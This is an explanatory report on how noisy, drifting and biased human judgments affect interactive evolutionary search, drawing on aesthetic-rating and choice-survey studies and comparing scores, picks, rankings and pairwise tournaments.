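# Noisy and inconsistent human judgments in interactive evolutionary search and preference learning

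## How a person's judgments steer an evolutionary search

Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) searches for a good design, image, sound or machine setting using a person's judgments in place of a computed measure of quality. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm holds a population of candidates, computes a fitness score for each, and breeds the next population mostly from those with the highest scores. Engineers can do this for a bridge because a program can calculate weight and strain, but nobody has a formula for how natural a hearing aid sounds to its wearer. In IEC, the wearer listens to several settings and says which are better, and the program breeds new settings from those.

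In interactive evolutionary search, fitness comes from a human rater, who gets tired, changes their mind and sometimes clicks the wrong picture. Random error occurs when the rater gives a picture a 4 and later a 3 for no lasting reason. Drift is a change over the session, as when the rater grows stricter or comes to like something else. Bias is an error that keeps the same direction however often the question is repeated, as when the rater favors whatever is at the top left of the screen.

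The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the program that started the field for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), to show how far small inherited changes can go when someone keeps selecting among them. *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* describes a screen with a parent figure in the middle and fourteen offspring around it. Each figure was a branching line drawing that the program grew from nine numbers, called genes. The offspring differed from their parent by a small increase or decrease in a gene. The player clicked one figure, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen offspring of its own. After many rounds, these "biomorphs" looked like insects and flowers. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, instead describes nine drawings per screen, and reports that a great many readers wrote their own versions of the program.

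*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed some 250 papers and gave two definitions of IEC. The broad one covers any evolutionary optimiser with an interactive interface, such as a hospital scheduling program whose constraints the head nurse can edit. The narrow one requires that a person's subjective evaluation of the outputs serve as the fitness, and this report uses IEC in that sense. The survey's examples extend beyond art. In one, witnesses evolved a suspect's face from their overall impression, without having to recall the nose and chin separately. In another, three professional tasters at a Berlin roasting company steered a search over mixtures of five kinds of bean until they could not tell the blend from the target coffee.

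### One generation

*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for evolving pictures of shoes and faces. A neural network trained on photographs turns a list of 20 numbers into a picture, and the list serves as the picture's genes.

The program first draws 20 lists at random and shows the 20 pictures. The rater clicks the ones with desirable traits, and those become the parents. If the rater picks three, the program keeps them and adds seventeen more lists to fill the screen. It makes fifteen by recombination, or crossover, which takes two parents and tosses a coin for each of the 20 numbers to decide which parent supplies it. The last two are new random lists, which keep introducing new features. Mutation then gives each parent and each recombined list an even chance of receiving some random noise, in an amount the rater sets with a slider. The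 network draws the next generation of pictures from the resulting lists.

Bontrager and colleagues point out that raters in this system can choose a face that looks nothing like their target because it has the right hair, hoping that crossover will carry the hair over to a better face. An analyst who assumes that every click marks the best overall picture would count this deliberate choice as an error.

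Selection is the step at which judgments become fitness, and it can take several forms. Raters may score every candidate on a scale. They may only mark candidates as chosen or not chosen, which is a scale with two levels; Takagi gives "simulated breeding" as one name for this. Or the program may hold tournaments, in which it draws a small group at random and keeps the winner. Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution & Foundation*, describe both of the last two for the same art program, Mutator, which dates from 1989. In normal use an artist sees 16 three-dimensional forms at once and selects some, and mutated copies of these replace the rest. In the new version the program shuffles the 16 forms into eight pairs, a judge picks the better of each pair, and the eight winners plus one mutant of each make up the next 16. Nobody has to put a number on anything. The best form always survives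 if the judge answers correctly, and one wrong answer removes it. (The judge in that experiment was a Google AI model, Gemini 1.5, in the artist's place.)

Interactive evolutionary search can also be used with image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. *Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) treats the whole sequence of noise as the genes. The rater sees ten pictures and picks two. The program blends their noise sequences in random proportions for the early steps, which settle the overall shape, and uses new noise in the remaining steps as mutation. The number of blended steps increases during the session, so the offspring resemble their parents more closely. The search started from assorted sofas and was consistently producing L-shaped ones by the seventh generation,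 though details such as the cushioning varied more. Kumada and colleagues picked the pictures themselves, so the result shows that the loop works but provides little evidence of how well it would work with other people.

### Short sessions and small populations

Takagi reports that a person will usually judge at most 10 or 20 generations, because judging is tiring. The population is also small. For pictures, it is limited to the number that fit on a screen together. For sounds or films, which the rater must judge one after another, it is limited to the number a person can remember and compare.

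Faster computers have not changed these figures much. Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to judge at least ten generations of 20 pictures for each task. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) showed only four floor plans at a time to reduce the rater's effort. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran the picture-breeding website Picbreeder with a vision-language model as the rater, and its instructions still set a session at 20 generations. Slow generators also add waiting time. Kumada and colleagues needed 40 to 50 seconds to generate each set of ten pictures, or about five minutes over seven generations.

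Sixteen candidates per generation over twenty generations allow at most 320 judgments. The UIUC Office of Technology Management, which markets inventions from the University of Illinois, notes that even moderate problems may need thousands of evaluations, some of them between solutions that look much alike. An IEC search gets only a small fraction of that number, and the rater provides even less information than the count suggests. Choosing two pictures from ten means picking one of 45 possible pairs, which gives at most 5.5 bits. The sofa took six such choices to reach the seventh generation. That is at most 33 bits, less than five letters of plain text at eight bits each. Everything else about the sofa came from the trained model and from chance.

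A rater makes so few picks that errors have little chance to cancel out. A program that evaluates a million candidates can misjudge thousands of them and still get the general direction right, but two mistaken picks out of twelve are a sixth of all the guidance the search receives. An early pick also shapes every later screen, because parents pass their traits to their offspring, and a candidate the rater does not pick is usually lost for good. Bontrager and colleagues saw some volunteers lose their best picture during the search. The floor-plan system chooses parents only from a small region of the design space and recentres that region on the plan the rater has just picked, so one careless click moves the whole search.

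Some designs ask for fewer judgments and let each one influence more candidates, including ones the rater hasn't seen. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues keep a large population, show the rater only a small subset every few generations, and ask for the single best. They report a tenfold cut in the number of evaluations.

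Two things make the short length of IEC sessions less of a problem. Evolutionary searches tend to progress fastest at the start, which is the only part a session reaches. The search also only has to reach the right area, not an exact point, because candidates that the rater cannot tell apart are equally good for the purpose. Takagi thought this was enough to make many tasks practical within the limits of a session, and cites small robots whose movements became interesting to children after five to seven generations with a population of nine.

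### A notation for value, shift and error

It helps to write down what a score is made of. Let s(x, t) be the score that a rater gives candidate x at time t. Then

s(x, t) = v(x) + d(t) + e(x, t)

Here v(x) is the candidate's true value to this rater, which the search should maximize. The shift d(t) is how far the rater's scale has moved by time t, and is the same for every candidate judged at that moment. The random error e(x, t) changes with each judgment and averages zero over many repeats.

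Suppose poster A has a true value of 4 and poster B a true value of 5. In the second generation the rater's scale has not shifted, but errors of +0.6 for A and −0.6 for B give them scores of 4.6 and 4.4, which puts them in the wrong order. Repeating the question would probably correct this. Ten generations later, the rater has seen many good posters and marks everything one point lower. B now scores about 4, although neither B nor the rater's liking for it has changed. The shift does no harm within that later screen, since it lowers every poster's score equally, but it does when the program compares B's new 4 with A's old 4.6. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, therefore describe IEC fitness as relative, meaning that a score rates a candidate against the others shown with it rather than on an absolute scale. They also call it discrete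 and noisy. A rater with only five or seven levels must give the same mark to candidates that differ slightly, which adds rounding error to the other errors.

Bias adds a further term, b(x), which stays the same from one repeat to the next. If a rater overrates every red poster by half a point, asking twenty times gives a precise estimate of v(x) + b(x) rather than v(x). Bias can also depend on how the question is presented. Before they settled on pairs, Banarse and colleagues showed Gemini up to a dozen images at once, shuffled the order and repeated the test 20 times. The model favoured the images that came first and seemed to overlook some of the later ones entirely. With a fixed order, it would have favoured the same images every time. Shuffling leaves the preference for early positions in place but spreads the advantage over different candidates, so for any one candidate the bias acts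 like random error and repeats can average it out.

A change of taste is different again, because then the value itself moves and v(x) becomes v(x, t). With both additions the full expression is

s(x, t) = v(x, t) + b(x) + d(t) + e(x, t)

In Takagi's account, the rater has a target somewhere in a mental space of impressions and judges each candidate by its distance from that target. The measured distance can fluctuate while the target stays where it is, which is error in the judgment. The target can also move, which really does make some candidates better and others worse. A rater who wanted a sombre poster at the start and a cheerful one by the end has made no mistake, and a program that changed the later answers to agree with the earlier ones would steer the search away from what the rater now wants.

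A single score is not enough to tell which term produced it. The average score may fall because the rater has become stricter, the rater's taste has changed or the candidates are worse. Even with perfect data, adding a point to every value and subtracting a point from every shift leaves all the scores unchanged, so the zero of the scale is set by convention, usually by making d zero at the start of the session.

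### Onemax and simulated raters

With real people v(x) is hidden, so it is hard to tell how badly their errors affected the search. Researchers therefore often test IEC methods on problems with known answers, using a program in place of the rater. Another reason to use a program, according to Pei and Takagi, is that a statistical comparison of two algorithms takes many runs, and a person's evaluations are not repeatable enough for that.

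The simplest such problem is Onemax, where the goal is to find the string of bits with the most ones. The string 10110 has a fitness of 3, and the best five-bit string is 11111. A simulated rater counts the ones, which gives v(x) exactly, then adds the shift and random error the experimenter chose. It may round the result to five levels, or report only which of a few strings scored highest. Quiroz and colleagues used Onemax because its fitness landscape is well known, and varied the amount of noise. Each bit contributes the same amount regardless of the others, so there are no false peaks where a search could get stuck. If the search finishes without noise but stalls with it, the noise caused the stall.

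Onemax is a limited model of taste because a one always raises the score, whatever the other bits are. In a real design, the value of one feature can depend on the others. For example, red lettering may improve a white poster and ruin a green one. Pei and Takagi prefer an artificial landscape of several overlapping hills with a broad slope toward the best region, and with scores grouped into a few levels to imitate a rating scale. Sfikas and colleagues gave their artificial users different selection criteria to imitate people who want different buildings. All of these simulated raters make only the errors programmed into them. A method that fails on Onemax with modest noise is unlikely to do better with people, but success on Onemax is weaker evidence of how it will perform with them.

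Known targets can also work with human raters. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026), 40 participants saw a target car wheel and repeatedly picked the closest match from four suggestions, for ten targets under each of two conditions. The optimiser was related to IEC but learned from choices without breeding. The experimenters could measure how well each suggestion overlapped with the target, and the errors were made by real people. The task leaves out taste, since the participants had no say in what counted as a good wheel.

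### The same loop in a reward model

Training an AI model on human preferences has the same three parts: judgments, a learned value and an optimiser. Typically, people compare two answers from a language model and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score the preferred answers higher, so that it can estimate v(x) for answers nobody has judged. An optimiser, often reinforcement learning, then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. IEC researchers had similar ideas early on. Takagi compared a child's choice among evolving toys to the reward in reinforcement learning, and Pei and Takagi describe training a model on a rater's first few generations, then using it in place of the rater with larger populations and more generations than a person would tolerate. They warn that one session yields too little data for an accurate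 neural network. Preference training avoids this shortage by pooling labels from many people, whose values, scales and biases may differ. In a live IEC session, the rater sees the consequences of a bad pick on the next screen and can steer away from them, whereas an optimiser using a finished reward model will keep optimising for an error in the learned value until someone collects new judgments.

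## How and why judgments change during a session

People who rate the same picture twice seldom give it exactly the same rating. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes, and then rate them all again in the same sitting. They gave each rating on an unmarked slider from 1 to 7. The changes between the two ratings averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.91. Since each change combines two random errors, the standard deviation of the error in a single rating is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 0.64 points.

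Taste can also change over longer gaps. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight paintings or photographs by preference, then rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most stable group, but even they moved each picture by an average of 1.07 places. Children under seven moved each picture by an average of 2.06 places, close to the average of 2.63 for two random orderings.

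Choices can be as inconsistent as scores. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two packages of care, or neither, and were given one of the choices twice. 57.9% gave the same answer both times, so the flip rate, the share of repeated comparisons in which a rater changes the first answer, was 42.1%. Choosing at random between the two packages would have given a flip rate of 50%.

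Memory can make raters look steadier than they are. When Pombo and colleagues had people rate a single photograph and then rate it again, the standard deviation of the change was only 0.24. It was 0.64 with sets of nine photographs. (Larger sets also meant a longer wait, and the experiment could not separate the two.) To estimate the part that memory plays, the researchers gave every photograph a person's name and asked people to rate it again from the name alone. They then assumed that a second rating combines a memory with a fresh look, and that the reliabilities of the two add up:

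1/σ_R² = 1/σ_M² + 1/σ_I²

Here σ_R is the standard deviation for ordinary repeats, σ_M for ratings from memory and σ_I for the fresh look alone. With 75 photographs, σ_R was 0.91 and σ_M was 2.23, which gives a σ_I of 1.00, so memory reduced the measured variation by about a tenth. With one photograph, σ_I was 0.52, and memory reduced the measured variation by more than half. An IEC program that repeats a candidate on the next screen would mostly test the rater's memory.

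None of these people were steering a search. An IEC rater usually has a goal in mind, which may make their judgments steadier, but they also have to judge candidates that are far more alike than a dog and a chair.

### Candidates that look alike

When two candidates differ in value by less than the rater's random error, chance largely determines how the rater orders them. This happens more often as a search proceeds, because later candidates tend to be closely related. Pombo and colleagues repeated their test with 75 photographs of sunsets and 75 shots of one fashion model in the same outfit and slightly different poses. The standard deviation of the change in rating was 1.31 for the sunsets and between 1.13 and 1.20 for the fashion shots, against about 0.9 for varied photographs. An extra point in the first rating predicted 0.86 of a point in a later one for the varied photographs, but only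 0.59 for the sunsets and 0.45 for the fashion shots.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a sunset that is truly one point better than another will get the lower mark 22% of the time, and one that is half a point better will get it 35% of the time. These figures probably apply better to a screen late in an IEC session than the figures for varied photographs do.

IEC researchers describe the same difficulty. Takagi notes that nobody can really tell a score of 62 from 63 on a 100-point scale. In *Solution to Resolve Cognitive Ambiguity in Interactive Customization of Product Shape*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) write that users are fairly sure of the best and worst designs on a screen but hesitate over the ones in between and keep changing their scores.

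In extreme cases, choices are too noisy to reveal any preference. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* reports choices no more consistent than simulated random ones, and suggests that participants may have been unable to tell the options apart. Random guessing also produces contradictory cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Comparing three options in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a rater who always guesses will produce a cycle about a quarter of the time.

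### The first few screens

At the start of a session, the rater does not know how good or varied the candidates will be. Someone who gives the first passable chair five out of five cannot rate a better one higher. Zeng and colleagues add that IEC users often cannot yet describe what they want. They cite a model by Yang in which judgments are noisy early, accurate in the middle and noisy again late.

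Surveys outside IEC have measured how consistency changes early in a session. *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* asked older people in Flanders to rate a series of short descriptions, and treated the gap between each rating and a fitted model's prediction as a sign of inconsistency. The gap dropped sharply after the first description and then stayed level. The oldest and least educated respondents showed the same pattern.

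Early errors can also be one-sided. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed a Danish survey in which 1,725 people who were not commuting chose between two journeys, up to eight times, on the basis of time and cost. In the first choice, so many people picked the journey on the left that travel time had no statistically significant effect. The preference for the left then faded quickly. Those first answers looked unusually orderly because a person who always picks the left-hand option is easy to predict, so a program that checked only for scatter would have rated them the best data in the survey.

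In both surveys, most of the improvement came after a single answer, which suggests that a short practice round would be enough. An IEC rater may need more practice, because the surveys had a fixed range of options, whereas a search can produce a kind of design that the rater has never seen. The rater then has to learn the range again.

### A moving scale

Because raters mark candidates relative to the rest of the screen, their scale can stretch as well as shift. Suppose that a rater gives the worst candidate on every screen a 1 and the best a 5, and spaces the rest in between:

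mark = 1 + 4 × (value − worst) / (best − worst)

A poster with a true value of 6 gets a 5 on a screen whose values run from 2 to 6. When it reappears later on a screen whose values run from 6 to 8, it gets a 1. The scale has also stretched, since a one-point difference in value changes the mark by one on the first screen and by two on the second. The shift d(t) cannot describe this stretching, and adding a constant to the later marks would not correct it.

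The psychological evidence for such rescaling is mixed. Pombo and colleagues varied the set of photographs and found that a photograph's rating did not detectably depend on the beauty of the others. But they showed the photographs one at a time, and people are less likely to compare a dog with a chair than to compare twenty related faces on one screen.

Ratings also drift when the set of items stays the same. On the second and third passes, Pombo's raters scored the sunsets about 0.2 points lower than at first and the fashion photographs about 0.1 points higher, while the average for the varied photographs did not change significantly. In a further test, people rated how far ellipses departed from a circle, and their ratings fell by about 0.2 even though they had seen examples of a 1, a 4 and a 7 before starting. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* reports a small rise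 in ratings of sound quality towards the end of a long test. Because the direction of drift varies, a program can't assume it in advance. It would have to show an earlier candidate again, as an anchor item, and check which way its rating has moved.

### The previous candidate

A judgment can also depend on what the rater saw just before, which psychologists call serial dependence. Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) tested this in *Love at second sight* with a task modelled on dating apps. Sixteen women saw 30 men's profile pictures ten times each in random order, for 0.3 seconds at a time, and called each one attractive or unattractive. They were more likely to call a face attractive if the one before it had been attractive. The face two places back had a weaker effect, and the next face, which they had not yet seen, had none, as one would expect if the effect is real.

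In a second experiment, 16 other women saw half of the faces upside down, which disrupts face perception but leaves the two answer keys unchanged. An attractive previous face raised the share of "attractive" answers by about nine percentage points when both faces were the same way up, and by about four when only one was upside down. Taubert and colleagues conclude that the effect is partly perceptual, with some tendency to repeat the previous answer.

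Ratings of paintings show a similar effect. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, Kim, Burr and Alais (2019) found that people rated a painting higher after seeing a more attractive one, especially when the two were close in appeal. People rated every painting 20 times, each time after a different random sequence (University of Sydney, *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder*, 2019). David Alais says in the same piece that many people would expect a painting to benefit from following an ugly one instead.

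In some experiments, judgments instead move away from the previous one. In *Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* (2018), ratings of single images fell after a highly rated image and rose after a poorly rated one. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found a pull towards the previous answer and, at the same time, a push away from the previous item, for both faces and ringtones. When the experimenters told people the value of the previous item after each trial, the push disappeared and the pull weakened but remained. Expectations can also matter. In an experiment described in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, gymnastics judges scored a gymnast closer to the previous one if they believed that the two shared a nationality, and further away if they did not.

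Similarity between successive images explains part of the disagreement. Pombo and colleagues found no serial dependence among varied photographs. Among sunsets, however, each extra point given to the previous image was associated with a rating 0.12 points higher for the current one, and among fashion photographs the increase was 0.18 points. A slow shift in the rater's scale could explain some of this, since it would raise or lower neighbouring ratings together. Such a shift is less likely to explain Taubert's result, which also held when the experimenters classified the preceding faces by other students' opinions.

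The effect is small compared with ordinary random error. Changing the order between passes, instead of keeping it fixed, accounted for about 11% of the variance in rating changes for the fashion photos and made no difference for the sunsets.

These findings apply best to IEC with sounds or films, which the rater must judge one after another. With pictures on one screen, the rater can look back and forth, which participants in these experiments could not do. Shuffling the order helps, just as shuffling positions helps when raters prefer certain parts of the screen. If the program always plays the previous winner first, the order biases the judgment of the second item in the same direction every time.

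### Fatigue, boredom and practice

Much of the IEC literature treats fatigue as the main threat to good judgments, and Takagi calls it the biggest remaining problem in the field. *User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2011) states that a tired user "probably misleads the algorithm", and attributes the tiredness to the effort of keeping evaluations in line with preferences. On that account, raters may tire because they are being consistent, so it matters how long they can keep it up.

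The evidence from IEC is mostly about users' effort. Takagi describes tests in which users evolved settings for processing speech. With a single recording throughout, users could easily compare the settings, but they became bored and tired. Giving each candidate one of 20 recordings at random relieved the boredom but made comparison harder. Using one recording for a whole generation and changing it for the next worked best. Those tests compared ease of use and search speed, which don't show whether a rater contradicts themselves more often in generation 15 than in generation 2. Takagi also cites simulations based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, but any of the causes in this section can produce such fluctuations.

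For direct measurements of consistency over time one has to go to surveys, where researchers have argued about fatigue for decades. Much of the worry goes back to a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, who found that errors increased over a series of up to sixteen choices. Daly later joined Hess and Hensher to check the result on five more surveys with over 7,000 respondents. In these surveys, people made between eight and sixteen choices among journeys that differed in features such as time, cost and safety. For a choice between A and B at position t in the series, the model behind the analysis is

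P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_t (V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the values that the model assigns to the two journeys. The number α_t measures how closely the answers follow those values. With a difference in value of 1, people choose the better journey 73% of the time if α_t is 1, and 62% if it has fallen to 0.5. A tiring respondent should show a falling α_t.

Hess and colleagues found no clear downward trend in α_t in any of the five surveys. In several samples it rose, as it would if people were learning the task. Each respondent saw the choices in a different random order, so hard questions were not concentrated at the end. Hess and colleagues doubt that all earlier studies took this precaution.

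Their review of those studies found equally mixed results. Several found that consistency improved for the first six to ten choices and then declined. In one sixteen-choice survey, the last answer was the most reliable. Another study found a decline among people who answered online but none among those who answered by post. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (2014) found that errors increased from each of three batches of questions to the next, and attributed this to fatigue. Preferences also seemed to differ slightly between batches, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

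How far this applies to IEC depends on what counts as a judgment. A rater who makes one pick per screen gives sixteen answers in sixteen generations, about as many as in the longest of Hess's surveys. A rater who scores all sixteen candidates on every screen gives sixteen in the first generation alone and could give 320 in a session. The dating experiment, with 300 judgments, comes closer to that number. Neither the average share of "attractive" answers nor the influence of the previous face changed significantly over those judgments. But the experiment had only sixteen participants, and the published comparison does not show whether their random error increased. Hess and colleagues also cite a survey with 96 choices, in which consistency improved up to a point and then got worse.

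Unlike the surveys, IEC cannot shuffle what it shows, because each generation of candidates descends from the last. Candidates usually grow more alike, so even a fresh rater would make more errors near the end. A rise in contradictions late in a session could therefore come from fatigue or from successful convergence. An experimenter could separate the two by showing the same pairs early and late, with enough other candidates in between to limit the help from memory. Because the difficulty of these pairs has not changed, a higher flip rate the second time would mean that the rater has got worse. An experimenter could also vary the length of work directly, as *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* did with 72 examiners of spoken English, who scored recordings under four combinations of daily hours and unbroken stretches of work.

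There is good evidence that fatigue makes people stop, but only weak evidence that it is the main reason their judgments are inconsistent. Practice makes judgments more consistent, at least over the first several. In a session of ten screens with one pick on each, the first screen and near-identical candidates are therefore a bigger concern than exhaustion.

### Shifting attention and changing taste

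A rater may weigh a poster's features differently from one comparison to the next. Suppose posters A and B differ most in colour, and the rater prefers A. B and C differ most in layout, and the rater prefers B. C and A differ most in lettering, and the rater prefers C. These choices form a cycle, even though each reflects a real preference. Unlike a cycle produced by guessing, this one may well recur when the program repeats the questions, because the rater again focuses on the same feature in each pair.

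Attention can also vary from one viewing to the next. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, people assessed three-dimensional models of faces after cleft lip surgery, then assessed them again two weeks later. Agreement between the two assessments ranged from slight to fair. The raters could turn the models freely, and the paper suggests that viewing them from different angles added to the variation. Evolved furniture or car bodies on a rotating display would raise the same problem.

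Some of these changes follow a pattern over the session. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of beef buyers in Sweden, cites research in which people relied on the brand or country of origin in their first choice and drew finer distinctions later. In parts of Hess's data, people became more sensitive to tolls or running costs as the session went on. Nurses who made twelve choices between shift patterns for *Balancing the rota* became more averse to losing whole weekends, while their views on pay and night work stayed fairly steady. The study could not establish whether the nurses were working out what they wanted, simplifying because they were tired, or answering strategically.

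IEC encourages changes of this kind because it shows people options they had not thought of. Quiroz, Louis and Dascalu regard this as one of its benefits. In their view, users who explore many solutions come to understand the problem better and may revise their initial requirements. Someone who set out to design a plain vase may see a fluted one in the sixth generation and want that from then on, which is a change in v(x, t) in the notation for scores. A survey of travellers is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the travellers were not trying to design something new.

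Several of these causes could explain a single pair of contradictory answers. They are easier to tell apart when the program has recorded the order of presentation and repeated some questions.

| Source of variation | Type | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that look alike | Random error | Flips and cycles mostly among candidates with similar scores |
| Unfamiliarity at the start | Random error; bias if the rater falls back on a habit | Scattered or one-sided answers on the first screens |
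| Scoring relative to the screen, or a creeping scale | Drift | Anchor items get new marks but keep their order |
| Influence of the previous candidate | Random error if the order is shuffled; bias if it is fixed | Marks vary with the quality of the candidate before |
| Fatigue and boredom | Random error that grows with time | Flip rate rises on pairs of unchanged difficulty |
| Attention to different features | Random error if attention wanders; bias if the pair directs it | Cycles, which recur if the pair directs attention |
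| Deliberate change of taste | Drift | Old candidates change order and stay in the new order |

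## Choosing what to ask: scores, picks or pairs

The way an IEC program asks for a judgment affects which of the rater's errors reach the search. The table compares the usual formats for a screen of 16 candidates. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so the table's figures are upper limits for a rater who never makes a mistake.

| Format | Work for the rater | Most it can convey | Errors it removes | Errors it invites |
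|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores out of 100 | 16 fine scores | 106 bits | Most ties | Arbitrary small differences; a moving scale |
| Scores out of five | 16 rough scores | 37 bits | Most arbitrary small differences | Ties; a moving scale |
| Picking three favourites | Three clicks, after looking over the whole screen | 9 bits | Shifts of the scale | Loss of all differences among the other 13 |
| Full ranking | 45 comparisons or more, if made in pairs | 44 bits | Ties; shifts of the scale | Arbitrary order among lookalikes |
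| Knockout in pairs | 15 comparisons | 15 bits | Shifts of the scale | Preference for one side; luck of the draw |

### Fine and coarse scores

Most of the 106 bits in a screen of fine scores are noise. If the candidates' true values and the rater's random errors are both normally distributed, and the true values have twice the standard deviation of the errors, one score carries ½ log₂(1 + 2²), or about 1.2 bits, of information about a candidate's true value, however fine the scale is.

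Coarse scores add error because the rater has to round. If the marks are w points apart, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about w/√12. In the beauty ratings that Pombo and colleagues collected, the random error in one rating was about 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing that scale into five equal bands would add a rounding error of 0.35, for a total of √(0.64² + 0.35²), or 0.73, which is 14% more than the random error alone. With only two bands, the total would be 1.08, or 68% more.

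Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, tested whether people find coarse scores easier to give. Eighteen people used a program that evolved drawings of faces, and after three generations with each version they rated how easy it was to judge and score the faces. When the faces appeared one at a time, people found a five-level scale significantly easier than a 196-level one. In a further test, ten people gave rough scores, then made fine adjustments after the program sorted the faces by score. They found this easier than giving rough scores alone. Takagi and Ohya (1996), in *Discrete fitness values for improving the human interface in an interactive GA*, report the same two results. These tests measured how easy the scoring felt over a few generations. They are often cited as evidence about fatigue, but they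 did not measure whether people tired less over a full session or contradicted themselves less.

Takagi and colleagues tested how rounding affects the search by replacing the person with a computed score and running the program for 1,000 generations, using either exact scores or scores rounded to 3 to 15 levels. All versions progressed at nearly the same rate over the first 20 generations. Adding noise modelled on one person, who had scored the same faces five times, made no practical difference. Takagi later reported that the harm from rounding became significant only after tens or hundreds of generations, longer than most IEC sessions.

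Rounding can do harm much sooner with a different optimiser. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a point that moves through the design space. Its next step combines its previous movement with pulls towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited. *Influence of Fitness Quantization Noise on the Performance of Interactive PSO* (Nakano and Takagi, 2009) compared a swarm with a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidates by crossover and mutation, on eight mathematical test functions. On one of them, a curved valley whose lowest value is zero, both methods got within 0.01 of the minimum in ten generations when they had exact scores. With a simulated rater who used five levels, the genetic algorithm was at 4.5 after ten generations and the swarm was at 25.6.

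This rater also scored each generation relative to its own best and worst, so rounding was not the only possible cause. Nakano and Takagi therefore varied the number of levels from 5 to 1,000 and kept everything else the same. The swarm did better with more levels on all eight functions, while the genetic algorithm hardly changed, probably because it uses scores only to choose parents, and a slightly worse parent still passes on useful traits. In a swarm, every candidate moves towards a stored best point. When several candidates tie for the top score and the program chooses one at random, a poor choice can misdirect them all. Using the average position of the tied candidates helped on two functions with a single optimum, but on a function with several optima, that average can fall in a poor region between them.

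### Picks and rankings

Picking favourites takes less effort than scoring, but Takagi notes that it also makes the search less effective. The program treats a candidate the rater almost picked the same as the worst one on the screen. Some programs give every rejected candidate a small fitness instead of zero. Others give higher fitness to rejected candidates whose genes are closer to a favourite's, which helps only if similar genes produce similarly attractive designs. Picking also doesn't completely remove the effects of drift. If raters can choose any number of favourites, they pick fewer as their standards rise, which leaves fewer parents.

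A full ranking keeps the differences that picks discard, but the rater has to order the candidates even where they have no preference. Sixteen candidates have 16! possible orders, which is more than 2⁴⁴, so a program that builds the ranking from yes-or-no comparisons needs at least 45 comparisons in the worst case. Many of these are between middling candidates, where raters hesitate most. Combining rough scores with fine adjustment gets close to a ranking with less work, because the program sorts the faces by score first and the rater then only has to compare neighbours. The rater can also leave two faces tied.

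### Why pairs cancel a shift

In the notation for scores, the difference between two candidates that the rater judges at the same moment is

s(A, t) − s(B, t) = v(A) − v(B) + b(A) − b(B) + e(A, t) − e(B, t)

The shift d(t) is the same for both, so it cancels. The biases cancel only if they are equal, and both random errors remain. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2.

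Posters A and B from the earlier example have true values of 4 and 5. If the rater compares them side by side, a change in strictness doesn't affect which one the rater picks. A stretched scale doesn't either, because it changes the size of the gap between the posters but not which one is ahead. Random error still matters. With an error of 0.64 in each judgment, the rater picks the wrong poster about 13% of the time.

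Like pairs, scores from the same screen can be compared even if the rater's scale changes between screens, provided it stays fixed while the rater works through each one. A genetic algorithm that compares scores only within a generation therefore gains little protection from switching to pairs. Pairs help more when the program compares scores across generations, as a particle swarm does with its remembered best points, or when the rater judges twenty sounds in a row and may grow stricter along the way.

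In pairwise comparisons, a preference for the left-hand item gives that item a constant advantage, so the program should randomly place each candidate on the left or right. Pairwise answers can also form cycles, which a set of scores cannot.

### Knockout tournaments

Comparing 16 candidates in every possible pair takes 120 questions. A knockout tournament takes only 15, or n − 1 for n candidates, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. But Takagi warns that only the winner's place is reliable. Even if the rater never makes a mistake, the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round and be eliminated alongside the worst. In a random draw of 16, the two best candidates have a 47% chance of starting in the same half, in which case they meet before the final and a weaker candidate finishes as runner-up.

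A knockout tournament's winner is less reliable when the rater makes mistakes. The best of 16 candidates has to win four matches, so if the rater judges each match correctly 90% of the time, that candidate wins the tournament only 66% of the time.

A program can reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw by also asking how much better each winner was. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) describes a scheme that gives the champion 10 points and every other candidate the score of the candidate that beat it, minus the margin of the loss. A candidate that loses narrowly to the champion in the first round still gets a high score. However, the rater again has to judge how far apart the candidates are.

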